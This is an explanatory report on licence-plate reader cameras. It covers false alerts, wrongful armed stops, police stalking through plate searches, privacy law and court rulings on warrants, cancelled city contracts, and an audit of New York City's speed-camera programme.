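A calculation with invented numbers shows how misreads produce false alerts. Suppose that plates have three letters and three digits, which allows 17,576,000 combinations, and that 10,000 of them are on the hotlist. Cameras read 100,000 plates a day and misread 3% of them, or 3,000. If each misread is equally likely to produce any combination, about one in 1,758 will match a plate on the hotlist, which gives about 1.7 false alerts a day.

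Suppose 20 wanted cars pass the cameras that day. The software reads about 19.4 of them correctly and produces 1.7 false alerts on average, so about 8% of the alerts are false. If only one wanted car passes, the cameras produce on average 0.97 true alerts and the same 1.7 false ones, so about 64% of the alerts are false, even though the software is just as accurate. If no wanted cars pass, every alert is false. A suburb with few stolen cars should therefore expect a larger share of its plate readers' alerts to be wrong than a city with many.

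Cameras mostly misread characters that look alike, so the software usually mistakes a plate for one that is nearly identical. Most drivers have no such near match on the hotlist, so their risk of a false alert is close to zero. But a driver whose plate differs from a stolen one only by having an O instead of a zero might set off an alert on every trip to work.

Strings close to a real plate number are also more likely than random strings to be real plates, since states tend to issue numbers in sequence. If the state in the example had issued only five million numbers and every misread matched one of them, the cameras would produce six false alerts a day instead of 1.7. A confidence threshold would lower that figure. The Institute for Justice found that some officers enter several versions of a wanted plate to allow for misreads. This raises the number of false alerts, because any of those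 versions may belong to another driver.

Figures from Roseville, California, suggest that the 64% case is plausible. Over two years Flock sent the city's police 1,427 alerts about cars that were supposedly stolen or used in a felony, and in 71% of them the cameras had misread the plate. Langley told The Drive that officers doubt fewer than one alert in a million. The Roseville figures appear in the institute's list under January 2023, and the software may have improved since then, but hardly enough to explain the difference. Langley's number probably depends on officers bothering to tell Flock when an alert is wrong.

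### Numbers that should not be on the list

Even a camera that read every plate correctly would get innocent people stopped if the hotlist was wrong. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) provides the best official evidence, covering August and September 2025. The Los Angeles police read plates 210.6 million times in those two months. In 161 of the alerts from cameras in police cars, officers confirmed that the plate matched the hotlist but then found that the vehicle had not been stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of stolen vehicles, so the police looked into roughly one vehicle that had not been stolen for every two they recovered.

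The ratio is rough. The inspector general found that the department does not fully or accurately record what officers do after an alert, and that police cars with two camera systems produce duplicates. The figure of 161 also counts alerts rather than traffic stops, and some of the cars may have been parked and empty.

Some press coverage blamed the wrong company. The Record's *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety* repeated a report that Flock had wrongly identified the 161 vehicles, but Flock's cameras in Los Angeles were on poles, and Axon supplied the roughly 1,500 cameras inside police cars. The cameras had read the plates correctly, so it made little difference which company supplied them.

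Many of these errors involve rental cars. A customer keeps a car too long, the firm reports it stolen, and the police leave it on the hotlist after it turns up. In 2018 officers held Brian Hofer and his younger brother at gunpoint because their rental car had once been stolen and nobody had updated the list after the police recovered it. Officers can also enter the wrong number. In Colorado three drivers were stopped repeatedly because police had put their plates on a hotlist by mistake.

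Such errors are hard to correct because only the agency that made an NCIC entry can change it. Other forces can tell Flock's software to ignore the entry, but only within their own area. Langley would like any force to be able to challenge another's entry, which would then be removed unless the force that made it defended it within a day or a week. He would also have entries expire after a week or a month unless an officer renewed them. Flock already requires an expiry date on local hotlists. A car that really was stolen would drop off the list if a detective forgot to renew its entry, but that seems better than pointing guns at people who have since rented the car.

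### A Range Rover in Plymouth

On 28 June 2026, car reviewer Joel Feder and his wife drove a borrowed Range Rover to a shop in Plymouth, Minnesota. As they were leaving, four police cars boxed them in, and officers with their hands on their guns shouted at them to get out. The police told him the car's plates were stolen. They had been following the car on Flock's cameras for days, according to Feder (2026), in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*.

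The Range Rover had a New Jersey manufacturer's plate, which carmakers use on cars they lend out. Its number was 34 10 DTM, with the 10 much smaller than the rest. Another car from the same fleet had carried 34 03 DTM at a photo shoot in Los Angeles, where somebody lost the plate. The company reported the loss, and the number went into NCIC as 34DTM.

So the hotlist entry left out the small 0 and 3. When Feder drove past a camera, the matching process also left out the small 1 and 0 on his plate, which reduced the two different numbers to the same five characters.

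It is less clear whether the software failed to read the small digits or read them and ignored them. Feder at first thought it had not registered them. Jalopnik reports that Flock's communications chief, Joshua Thomas, later insisted that the software "correctly read what it was supposed to read". It had searched for 34DTM and found those characters, and its instructions did not rule out plates with additional ones. Thomas blamed the people who entered an incomplete number. He has a point, but a program also has a serious fault if it treats part of a plate as the whole plate without telling the officer.

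The Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) shows that an officer checked the alert before the stop by looking up 34DTM in NCIC, where he found a manufacturer's plate that the Los Angeles police had reported lost. But he had taken that number from the alert, which was itself based on NCIC, so the search could only return the same mistaken entry. If he had looked up 3410DTM, the number visible in Flock's photograph, he would probably have found nothing. He had time to do this, because he found the car empty outside the shop and waited there with his colleagues for the driver to come back.

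Officers cleared up the mistake only after the stop. They ran the VIN, which showed no theft, and one of them spoke by phone to the company's fleet manager, who explained the small digits. The officer realised that every car in the fleet with a similar plate would trigger the same alert, and he told Feder that four others around Minnesota were already triggering it. The Plymouth police could not fix the entry themselves. It belonged to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, not to the city police named in the report.

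According to Pickup Truck +SUV Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026), Jaguar Land Rover told reviewers that only one plate was missing, but police still stopped the site's Tim Esterdahl in a Range Rover with the plate 34 08 DTM. Esterdahl had read Feder's article and could explain. This time the VIN, which is supposed to settle doubts about a plate, made the car look more suspicious, because the company had never sold the car and the officer's computer had no record of it.

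In September Plymouth's council voted six to one to cancel the city's contract with Flock. The police chief had defended the cameras as a way to solve crimes. The mayor, who cast the only vote to keep the contract, said he was weighing residents' safety against Flock's "bad PR", as Feder reports in *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* (2026).

### The right plate and the wrong suspect

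The worst outcomes have come when the plate reader worked. In Volusia County, Florida, a driver caused a crash that killed three people and fled. Investigators found maroon paint on the vehicle the driver had hit, and a witness remembered a maroon vehicle and part of its plate. Lindsey Isaacs drove a black Dodge Durango with no visible damage and a plate that did not match. Police arrested her anyway months later because Flock's cameras had recorded her car in the area, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). Prosecutors charged her with eight felonies, including vehicular homicide.

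Isaacs spent 13 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Her lawyer had analysed the times and distances, presumably to show that her car could not have been at the crash. FOX 35's *How in the world can this big of a mistake be made?* reports that police have since arrested someone else, who now faces charges.

In late September 2026 Isaacs told her story to a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. According to a summary in Slashdot's *Flock Blamed for Wrongful 13-Day Imprisonment and a Police Stalking Incident* (2026), a Flock camera misidentified her car. *Welcome to the new traffic stop, where it's your word against AI's* (Fix, 2026) is more accurate. The camera correctly recorded that the car was there, and the mistake was to infer that its driver had committed the crime. Many other cars must have passed the same cameras. That her Durango was among them was a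 reason to check it, but the paint, the missing damage and the partial plate were all reasons to rule it out.

Police in San Diego made a similar mistake in 2025 without having a plate number. They were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking, and used a Flock feature that searches for vehicles by make, model, colour and other details. The search found a red Alfa Romeo that had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one of them spent nearly a month in jail.

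The Institute for Justice lists four people who spent more than a week in jail after a plate-reader error, including Isaacs and the passenger in San Diego, and attributes none of the cases to a misread character. This makes sense because an officer can discover a misread by checking the plate on the car, so the mistake tends to cause a terrifying few minutes. If the police have wrongly inferred that a driver was at a crime, nothing at the roadside will correct them, and the suspect may need a lawyer or luck. In Reidsville, North Carolina, officers accused a man of reckless driving based on a Flock image, and he cleared himself because he still had a receipt from Wendy's.

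### How often it happens

Nobody knows how many innocent people American police stop because of plate readers. By July 2026, the institute had found 27 cases since 2018 in press reports and court records, most of them since 2023. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at people before realising the mistake. Machine errors caused about a third of the cases, and in the others officers entered the wrong information or misunderstood the reader's output. The list has since grown to 36 entries.

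These numbers are good evidence that such stops happen and of how they go wrong, but they can't be used to calculate a rate. The institute counts only stops involving fixed cameras, not those on police cars, so the alerts in the Los Angeles audit would not be included. It says its total is probably an undercount. The share of stops involving guns is probably too high, since drivers who are quickly released with an apology seldom contact a reporter or a lawyer.

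The split between machine and human error is also unreliable. For example, the list describes Feder's stop as a misread, although the trouble began with an incomplete entry. One of the list's 36 items is the Roseville figure, which covers about a thousand bad alerts rather than a particular stop.

The institute knows of only one place that regularly publishes its errors, Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period there, at least a third of the stops that followed a Flock alert ended with officers releasing the driver because of data problems. The proportion in the Los Angeles audit is nearly the same, with 161 wrong alerts out of 498 wrong alerts and recoveries combined. Two places are too few to generalise from, and their counts include different things, but they suggest that the 27 cases are a tiny part of the total. Oak Park ended its contract in August 2025, after its oversight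 board found no evidence that the cameras played a meaningful role in any investigation.

### Flock's defence

Flock responds to such cases by saying that its alerts are only investigative leads, which officers must verify. This is correct about what an alert can prove. InvestigateTV, an American investigative news programme, reviewed records and body-camera footage from three armed stops to find out whether police treat alerts that way. *Flock Camera Alerts Lead to Armed Stops of Innocent Drivers, Records Show* (The Atlanta Focal, 2026) reports its findings.

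In February 2026, officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, stopped a black Tahoe at gunpoint and handcuffed a man and a woman, whose six-week-old baby was in the back. Their plate ended in X, and the stolen car's ended in Y. The officers didn't compare the two numbers until after they had handcuffed the couple, though it would have taken only a few seconds.

*Kansas v. Glover* allowed an officer to stop a truck on an inference from its plate, so a lead may well be enough for a stop, but that doesn't make it enough for drawing a gun. Officers have some excuse, since they have reason to be afraid when a car is reported stolen or its driver armed, and they have little time when the car is moving. Flock also knows that they skip the checks. Langley told The Drive that people will make mistakes despite all the training, and that the company sets such a high bar for sending an alert for this reason. Since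 Flock expects officers to act on its alerts without checking them, it can't put all the blame on officers who do.

Amber Newell's case reflects worse on the police. Officers investigating a homicide in Milwaukee had entered her car in NCIC, and on 27 July 2026 other officers pulled her over at gunpoint with two children in the car. The police kept the car for about a week and a half to examine it, then gave it back without removing the entry. On 6 August, minutes after she collected it from the police tow lot, it passed a Flock camera in Brookfield. Officers surrounded her on the interstate with their weapons drawn.

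Newell told the officers where she had just been, and the car had a sticker from the evidence lot on it. The dispatcher had noted in the log that Milwaukee's entry was for a Buick Enclave, while the plate belonged to a silver Chevy Traverse, the car she was driving. Flock's software can recognise makes and models, so in principle it could have flagged the mismatch before anyone went after her. "We've just gotta go by what it says," one officer said on the recording. Other officers called outdated entries a constant problem.

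Newell and her boyfriend sat handcuffed in a patrol car until Milwaukee police called back to say they were no longer looking for the car or the plate. The officers let the couple go, but the car was still on the list, and someone noted in the dispatch record that it "may be a while till it's cleared from Flock". Brookfield's police chief later said that his officers "did not stop the 'wrong' vehicle", which is true, since the camera had correctly identified a car on the list.

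## Who may learn the name and the movements behind a plate

Police in Plymouth followed Joel Feder's borrowed Range Rover on camera for days before they knew who he was. Looking up the plate would have led them to the manufacturer, not to him. The plate number and a record of where cameras had captured it were enough for them to find him outside a shop.

A plate number is a pseudonym, a label that distinguishes its holder from others without giving a name. Anyone can read it, but only some people may look up the name and address behind it. A stranger can therefore report a dangerous driver without learning where the driver lives. This works only if the officials who keep the register refuse improper requests and nobody can easily work out the name another way.

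### Asking the register for a name

In July 1989 an obsessed fan shot the actress Rebecca Schaeffer dead at the door of her Los Angeles home. He had paid a private investigator, who used her name, not her plate number, to get her address from California's motor vehicle records. In 1993 Senator Barbara Boxer told the Senate that teenagers in Iowa had copied the plate numbers of expensive cars, got the owners' addresses from the state and robbed them at night. She said that in 34 states anyone with a plate number and a few dollars could get the owner's name and home address.

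Congress responded with the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994, which forbids state motor vehicle departments to release personal details from their records except for 14 listed uses. Police, courts and other public bodies may use the details in their work. Insurers may use them to investigate claims, carmakers to recall vehicles, and towing firms to tell owners where their cars are. Lawyers may use them in litigation, but in *Maracich v. Spears* (2013) the Supreme Court held that this exception did not cover lawyers seeking clients for a lawsuit. Anyone who knowingly obtains or uses the details for a purpose not on the list can be sued for at least $2,500.

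Licensed private investigators may still obtain a vehicle owner's details, but only for purposes the Act permits. A stalker could hire one and lie about the reason.

In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) gives keepers' details to the police and local councils. It may also give them to anyone else who shows "reasonable cause" for wanting them, which is a single broad test rather than a list of permitted reasons. Someone whose parked car was hit can apply, but private parking firms make far more requests, about 14.4 million in the year to March 2025, or one for every three licensed vehicles in the country.

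Private parking firms need the keeper's address because the law in England and Wales lets them pursue the keeper if nobody names the driver, which is owner liability applied to a private debt. A firm must belong to an accredited trade association, and it pays the DVLA £2.50 for each electronic request. Officials receive too many requests to examine the facts behind every ticket before they release a name. They rely on the firm's word and on later checks, so a keeper may first learn of a mistaken request when the demand for payment arrives.

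The American Act restricts the release of information from state records. A camera reads the number from the car itself, so the Act generally does not limit who may store the reading or search it later. British data protection law covers camera readings, but the police may keep them for a year.

### What four sightings reveal

One reading of a plate places a car at one location at one moment, which usually reveals very little. But the number stays the same, so anyone with several readings can connect them, such as four recorded by a town's cameras on a Tuesday.

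| Sighting | What it suggests alone | What it adds to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 6:50, leaving a cul-de-sac of 30 houses | A resident or an overnight guest | A possible home |
| 7:15, entering the hospital's staff car park | A hospital employee | A workplace |
| 18:30, at a church hall where Alcoholics Anonymous is meeting | Anyone with business nearby | A possible drinking problem |
| 20:10, returning to the cul-de-sac | A resident or a visitor | The car is probably kept there |

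If 60 adults live in the 30 houses, and the hospital employs one in 40 of the town's adults, then on average one or two people in the street work there. A neighbour, or anyone willing to search for hospital staff online, could name them without consulting the register. The third sighting would have been harmless alone, but it now suggests that a particular nurse is an alcoholic. That may be false, since she might have been giving somebody a lift or going to choir practice in the next room.

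In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analysed the mobile phone locations of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Singling out a record does not reveal the person's name, and the phones were located in far more places than plate readers cover. The example above also assumes a conveniently placed camera at the end of a cul-de-sac, whereas Norfolk, Virginia, puts its cameras mostly at busy junctions, in commercial areas and near motorway ramps.

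Repeated readings partly make up for missing cameras. In a lawsuit over Norfolk's system, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026) records that the city's cameras photographed the two plaintiffs' vehicles about 475 and 325 times in four and a half months. The system captured their full plates two or three times a day on average, and the city keeps readings for 21 days, so at any time it holds roughly 40 to 60 readings of each car. A driver who goes to the same mosque every Friday will probably pass the same camera three times in those 21 days.

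The police can already look up the name behind a plate, so plate readings mainly give them a record of where the person goes. The name is at greater risk if someone outside the police obtains the readings. Any permanent identifier has this weakness, including a fixed code for an AI agent.

### Officers who already knew the name

A rule about who may learn a driver's name doesn't stop an officer from following a former girlfriend. He already knows her name and usually her car, and he can find out where she is this evening by typing her plate number into the database.

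The fullest list of such cases is the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). It had more than 140 examples when the institute launched it in August 2026, and 279 by early December. The institute counts mistaken stops as well as stalking and other misuse, and it usually gives each officer a separate entry, so three suspended officers in Little Rock, Arkansas, account for three. Many entries are allegations that no court has tested. The institute's lawsuits over plate readers also give it a reason to look hard for abuse.

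The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) is a narrower list, drawn from press reports and public records, of cases that clearly involve partners, former partners or people an officer wanted to date. The institute had found at least 18 cases by late April and now lists more than 60, partly because more people have started looking. It says nearly all the officers lost their jobs and faced criminal charges. It calls the list an undercount because some cases never come to light and departments probably settle others quietly.

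A grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted an officer on 100 felony counts after he allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances. In Shively, Kentucky, an officer allegedly made thousands of searches for his child's mother, who had an order of protection against him. San Jose's police fired an officer for allegedly tracking a domestic violence victim on behalf of her abuser. In the Florida Keys, a deputy allegedly used a plate reader to find and pull over a woman he had met while guarding the set of a television show.

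Some disputed searches were official business. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had reportedly had an abortion. The search included cameras in states where abortion is legal. In *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, Sanders (2026) quotes the sheriff as saying that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his officers wanted to get her to a hospital. The Institute for Justice says the deputy who ran the search was acting for the woman's abusive partner. A log entry could not have shown which account was right.

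### Time limits, logs and warrants

Deleting readings sooner limits how far back an officer can look. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 cut the limit in Norfolk from 30 days to 21. In August 2026, Flock suggested seven days but left the decision to each police department. New Hampshire's far stricter law generally requires the police to delete a reading within three minutes unless it matches a hotlist, so they can catch a stolen car as it passes but can't build up a history of everyone else's movements.

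A seven-day limit still leaves a week of a person's routine on record. It does little against an officer who searches every day, because he can write down each result before the system deletes it. Police in Katy, Texas, fired an officer who had allegedly tracked his former partner for 11 months, far longer than any of these limits. Some systems don't delete readings on time. In Bangor, Maine, cameras kept them beyond the state's 21-day limit, and the manufacturer's technicians could not fix the problem.

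For years, search logs exposed few stalkers because hardly anyone read them, even though hundreds of searches for one plate stand out. According to the Institute for Justice, internal investigators discovered only a few of the stalking cases themselves. Most came to light when a victim complained. In Milwaukee, two people found an officer's searches for their plates on HaveIBeenFlocked.com, a website that collects logs some governments have made public. The officer had allegedly tracked them nearly 180 times in two months. Reporters found other cases by looking for unusual patterns in the same kind of data.

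Flock has since introduced a tool that helps departments look for misuse. In The Daily Signal's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*, the institute's Christopher Ingraham says he believes Flock offered it first in Georgia, which would explain why so many officers there have been caught at once. The database has at least seven entries for Hall County alone. If Ingraham is right, the logs already contained evidence of the misuse before the tool was introduced.

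A single improper search is much harder to spot. Norfolk's officers made 230,000 searches in two years, and three vague reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of them. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. Logs can also identify the wrong person. In Indianapolis, an officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. An auditor would have started with the colleague, much as a camera fine goes to an owner who wasn't driving.

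The institute wants the police to get a warrant before they search, by persuading a judge that they have probable cause. Its lawyers argue that audits at best catch officers after the damage is done. That criticism is fair, but a warrant rule would stop a stalker only if the software refused to search until somebody else had checked the warrant. Courts enforce the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, mainly by excluding evidence from trials, and a stalker does not intend to use his results in court. His victim might be able to sue him, but only if she found out about the search.

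Warrants also take time, and police sometimes need to find a car quickly. The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation credits plate readings from Georgia with helping it find a one-year-old taken from Tennessee. American law already lets police act without a warrant in an emergency, so a warrant rule would not necessarily have prevented that search. The rule would hinder police more in ordinary theft cases, where officers often search before they have a suspect.

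### Whether searching the readings needs a warrant

The police argue that state law makes drivers display their plates so that other people can read them, and that a camera records only what an officer on the corner could have written down. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that people driving on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another, and most judges have applied that ruling to plate readers. In October 2025, after the Virginia Court of Appeals reversed a Norfolk judge who had required a warrant, Flock Safety's *Flock Applauds Virginia Court of Appeals Ruling Affirming Constitutionality of LPR Cameras* counted two federal appeals courts and twenty federal trial courts on the company's side.

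Their opponents rely on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant for a suspect's phone location records. The records held 12,898 location points, about 101 a day, and the justices thought they revealed far more about the suspect's private life than anyone could learn by watching him in the street. In June 2026 the court extended this reasoning to Google's location history in *Chatrie v. United States*. Judges now have to decide whether a plate database is more like what an officer sees from a street corner or more like phone location records.

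In Norfolk, Lee Schmidt, a retired sailor, and Crystal Arrington, who runs a home healthcare business, sued over the city's 176 number plate cameras. On 27 January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city. The cameras stand in 75 clusters, and the judge compared their view to surveillance planes' photographs of Baltimore, each covered by a black sheet with 75 holes in it. Police could sometimes work out one route or connect a car with one church, but they could not follow all of anyone's movements. The judge also gave some weight to Virginia's law, which limits when police may use readings and requires audits. More cameras might change the result.

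Before the ruling, the plaintiffs answered the city's argument about gaps with a brief pointing out that phone records and aerial surveillance have large gaps too (Institute for Justice, 2025). In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers Virginia ruled against Baltimore's surveillance planes, even though they flew only by day and recorded people as blurred dots. According to the Institute for Justice, Norfolk's own police chief had said that drivers would find it hard to go far "without running into a camera".

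The judge's test was too strict, because someone can learn a great deal about a driver from a few regular trips, even if he was right that 75 clusters miss most journeys. The plaintiffs' difficulty was that the police had never searched for either of their plates, so nobody had used the readings to learn anything about them. They have appealed, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a brief supporting them in April, according to Stop Flock's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026).

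Melissa Kyle had a better case because a deputy in Tulsa, Oklahoma, had searched for her plate. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that he suspected the car only because it had California plates. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he had seen no violation. The R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) reports that the search returned more than 50 sightings over a month, which he used to trace her from Missouri towards the Arizona–California border and back. Police found 91 pounds of methamphetamine in the car. In October 2026 Judge Sara Hill ruled that the deputy had needed a warrant and excluded the evidence.

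Fifty sightings in a month is about what Norfolk holds on each of its plaintiffs, so the number of readings alone doesn't explain the different results. The deputy's search would probably have broken Virginia's law, which requires reasonable suspicion that somebody has committed a crime. A legislature can write that kind of rule more easily than a judge can decide how many sightings are too many. Police do not always follow Virginia's rule, though. An audit in Alexandria, Virginia, found at least 56 apparent misuses, most of them searches without a case number or an adequate explanation.

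Other judges have sided with the police since *Chatrie*. In September a federal court in California held that four photographs from each of two cities, obtained in a kidnapping investigation, were too little to count as a search under the Fourth Amendment, as Orin Kerr explains in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026). In late November a federal judge in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. He wrote that courts shouldn't speculate about what Flock may be able to do in future, and that the cameras give only a "snapshot" of where a car is, though that word describes one reading better than a month of them.

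San Jose faces two lawsuits. Civil liberties groups sued under California's constitution over police searches of readings from more than 500 cameras. According to *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026), a state judge dismissed the case on 2 October, the day after Hill's ruling. The judge followed an earlier California appeals decision that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. The groups are appealing (*Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss*, Cedar News, 2026). Three residents represented by the Institute for Justice filed the other suit in federal court in April.

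Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent cases point towards the cameras being unconstitutional. It seems too early to conclude this, given how many judges have disagreed. Flock expects higher courts to overturn Hill's decision. Besides the Norfolk appeal, challenges have reached three other federal appeals courts. One heard argument in July in a case from the South, and another was due to hear the Illinois challenge in September. In the third, the EFF and the ACLU filed a brief in November (Crocker, 2026, *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*). If these courts disagree with one another, the Supreme Court will be more likely to take a case.

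### Cities that have ended their contracts

Many cities have ended their plate reader contracts without waiting for the courts to rule. The Institute for Justice's *New Database Tracking Cancelations of License Plate Reader Contracts* (2026) listed 137 local governments by 28 August, leaving out those that had only paused their cameras or changed supplier. Tokson's November figure was lower, at more than 80 cities, perhaps because he was not counting counties and other local bodies. Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, ended their contracts in 2025, as Oak Park did, and Plymouth voted to do so this September. These are a small minority, since the institute says Flock has cameras in more than 5,000 cities.

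Misuse and uncontrolled sharing have prompted some of the shutdowns. Lufkin disabled all its Flock cameras after the case against its officer. Pflugerville, Texas, covered its cameras after a resident's records request showed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's readings. At the end of August, Florida ordered local police to remove plate readers from state highway land within 30 days, citing privacy, misuse and the technology's rapid spread, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Flock cameras must be pulled from Florida state roads within 30 days* (2026).

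A city can switch off only its own cameras. Norfolk's police can also search readings from 43 cameras that others operate in the city, and a driver from Plymouth will still pass cameras in any neighbouring town that has kept its contract.

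## What fines based on plates achieve and what they miss

New York City runs the largest speed-camera programme in the United States, with more than 2,200 cameras in 750 school zones. Owners pay a flat $50 fine, and no one gets points on their licence. Because the penalty is light, the city is a good place to test whether identifying cars is enough to change how people drive.

### From radar reading to payment

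A camera takes pictures when its radar detects a vehicle going more than ten miles an hour over the limit. Employees of Verra, the company that maintains the cameras, look at the pictures first and can reject an event for any of about 80 reasons, such as the vehicle being a fire engine or having no plate. Verra must also get the owner's details from the motor vehicle department within 14 business days for New York residents and 45 for everyone else, or the owner is not fined. A technician at the city's Department of Transportation (DOT) reviews the remaining events, and DOT mails a notice to each registered owner, who can pay, ask for a hearing or do nothing.

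Most of what is known about Verra's rejections comes from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera* (2024). NYC DOT's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2024) contains the figures for hearings, and the New York City Department of Finance's *Annual Report of New York City Parking Tickets and Camera Violations* (2025) contains those for payment.

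| Where an event drops out | Share lost | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Plate missing or temporary | 15.3% of events | January–June 2023 |
| Plate or vehicle obstructed | 6.7% of events | January–June 2023 |
| Verra's other reasons | About 19.5% of events | January–June 2023 |
| Owner wins a hearing | 0.3% of notices | 2023 |
| Owner has not paid after 90 days | 31.8% of tickets | Year to June 2025 |

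Of every thousand events, about 585 pass Verra's screening and roughly 400 lead to a payment within three months. The second figure is only a rough estimate because the payment rate covers all the city's parking and camera tickets, and the calculation doesn't account for events that DOT's technicians reject.

### The Comptroller's audit

The Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, published the audit in January 2024. The auditors thought DOT had put its cameras in suitable places and issued notices accurately. They also found that the average number of notices per fixed camera site fell from 123 a day in 2014 to fewer than 10 in 2022, and wrote that cameras "may have helped to change driving behavior".

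The caution was justified, because the average number of notices per zone can fall simply because a city adds cameras where fewer people speed. In 2014 the city could have cameras in at most 140 school zones, and it presumably started with streets where many people were speeding. By 2022 it had 750 zones, and the later ones probably had fewer speeders from the start. Suppose that the first 140 zones produce 100 notices a day each and the 610 added zones produce 10 each. The average falls from 100 to about 27 even if no driver slows down.

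The cameras' hours also changed. They first operated only around the school day, then from 2019 on weekdays between 6 am and 10 pm, and since August 2022 at all times. Longer hours should have raised the average, so they may hide some of the improvement. A rise in rejections has the opposite effect, because a speeding car with no plate produces no notice. DOT says that about 10% of events were rejected at the start of the programme, and Verra rejected 36.6% in 2022. After adjusting for this, a 92% fall in notices becomes a fall of about 88% in events, so hidden plates explain little of the fall, and the new sites could explain much more.

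The auditors' other evidence is weaker. They looked at 45 crashes that involved unsafe speed or aggressive driving and found that eight had happened near a camera. They did not say how much of the city's traffic passes near a camera, so it is unclear whether eight is low or high.

They mainly criticized the rejections, which reached 41.5% of events in the first half of 2023. In that period Verra rejected 748,468 events because the plate was missing or temporary, and another 327,714 because something blocked the plate or the vehicle. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander's Audit Finds Speed Cameras Reduce Speeding & Crashes* (2024) reports that rejections for missing and temporary plates had grown by over 5,000% since 2019. More cameras and longer hours account for some of that growth, but they don't obviously explain why Verra was rejecting a larger share of events.

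Nobody at DOT was checking whether Verra rejected the right events. The contract did not give DOT access to the rejected pictures, which Verra deleted after 45 days. The auditors examined 195 of the 424,528 events that Verra had rejected over six weeks in late 2022, and found that it had wrongly rejected 12. For example, reviewers had mistaken a postal vehicle for an emergency vehicle and had marked four pictures "no vehicle present" when there was one. In another 11 cases, Verra blamed late replies from the motor vehicle department but had no records to prove it. The auditors put the lost revenue at $865,500, but wrote that their samples could not be projected onto the whole programme.

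Some cameras led to very few notices. One in Queens recorded 702 events in December 2022 but produced only 13. The city was paying close to $4,000 a month for each of 40 mobile cameras, but it used only 19 on average in six months that the auditors checked in 2022 and 2023. It had overpaid Verra by $107,483 for cameras that were offline or had moved. DOT accepted all eight of the auditors' recommendations, including one to get access to the rejected pictures.

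### What the $108 million means

The audit is best known for its estimate that missing, temporary and obstructed plates cost the city $108 million in 2023. The auditors multiplied the 1,076,182 rejections in the two plate categories by $50 to get $54 million, then doubled that to cover the full year. They called the estimate conservative because rejections were rising.

That figure is the most the city could have collected for those events, though. It would have collected that much only if every one was an offence by an owner it could have found, and all the owners had paid in full. But some temporary plates are legal, and sometimes another vehicle blocks the camera's view. People who hide their plates to avoid fines are presumably less willing than most to pay them. If cameras do change behaviour, many of these drivers would also have slowed down after a ticket or two, leaving fewer fines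 to collect.

The number of events may still be too low. DOT later reported that 45% of events in 2023 were rejected and that plate fraud caused 65% of those rejections, or more than 3 million. That is nearly 50% more than the auditors' doubled figure. Either the problem grew quickly in the second half of the year, or the department counts more kinds of rejection as fraud.

The Manhattan Borough President's Office's *Ghost Car Governance*, written before September 2024, gives a much lower share. It reports that each month over 5% of vehicles passing the speed cameras, red-light cameras and toll stations of four public agencies have unreadable plates. Toll stations photograph every vehicle, while speed cameras record only those that seem to be speeding, so the difference may mean that drivers with unreadable plates speed more than others.

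New York City has published data since 2024 on the speeding and red-light violations it drops because a plate is unreadable, according to *NYC DOT Rejected Speed Camera + Red Light Violations* on reports.jehiah.cz. Speed-camera notices fell from 5.93 million in 2023 to 4.88 million in the year to June 2025. Fewer people may be speeding, or more may be hiding their plates, but it is impossible to tell which from the number of notices alone.

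### Better evidence that drivers slow down

Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck (2025) avoided this problem in *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* by counting crashes instead of notices. The city installed its cameras in stages between 2014 and 2023, so they could compare the change in collisions where cameras had gone live with the change elsewhere over the same period. A citywide fall with some other cause would cancel out. They used data on 700,000 collisions, 200,000 injuries and 18 million tickets.

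Over the seven months after a camera was installed, collisions nearby fell by 30% and injuries by 16%. These figures match compounded monthly falls of 5% and 2.5%, so they seem to describe the end of the seven months better than the average. Rutgers University's *STUDY* (2025) adds that the effect applied within 900 feet and that violations dropped sharply from the second month, as one would expect if drivers change their habits once the first ticket arrives. Rutgers, where Beck works, funded the research, which counted only collisions reported to the police.

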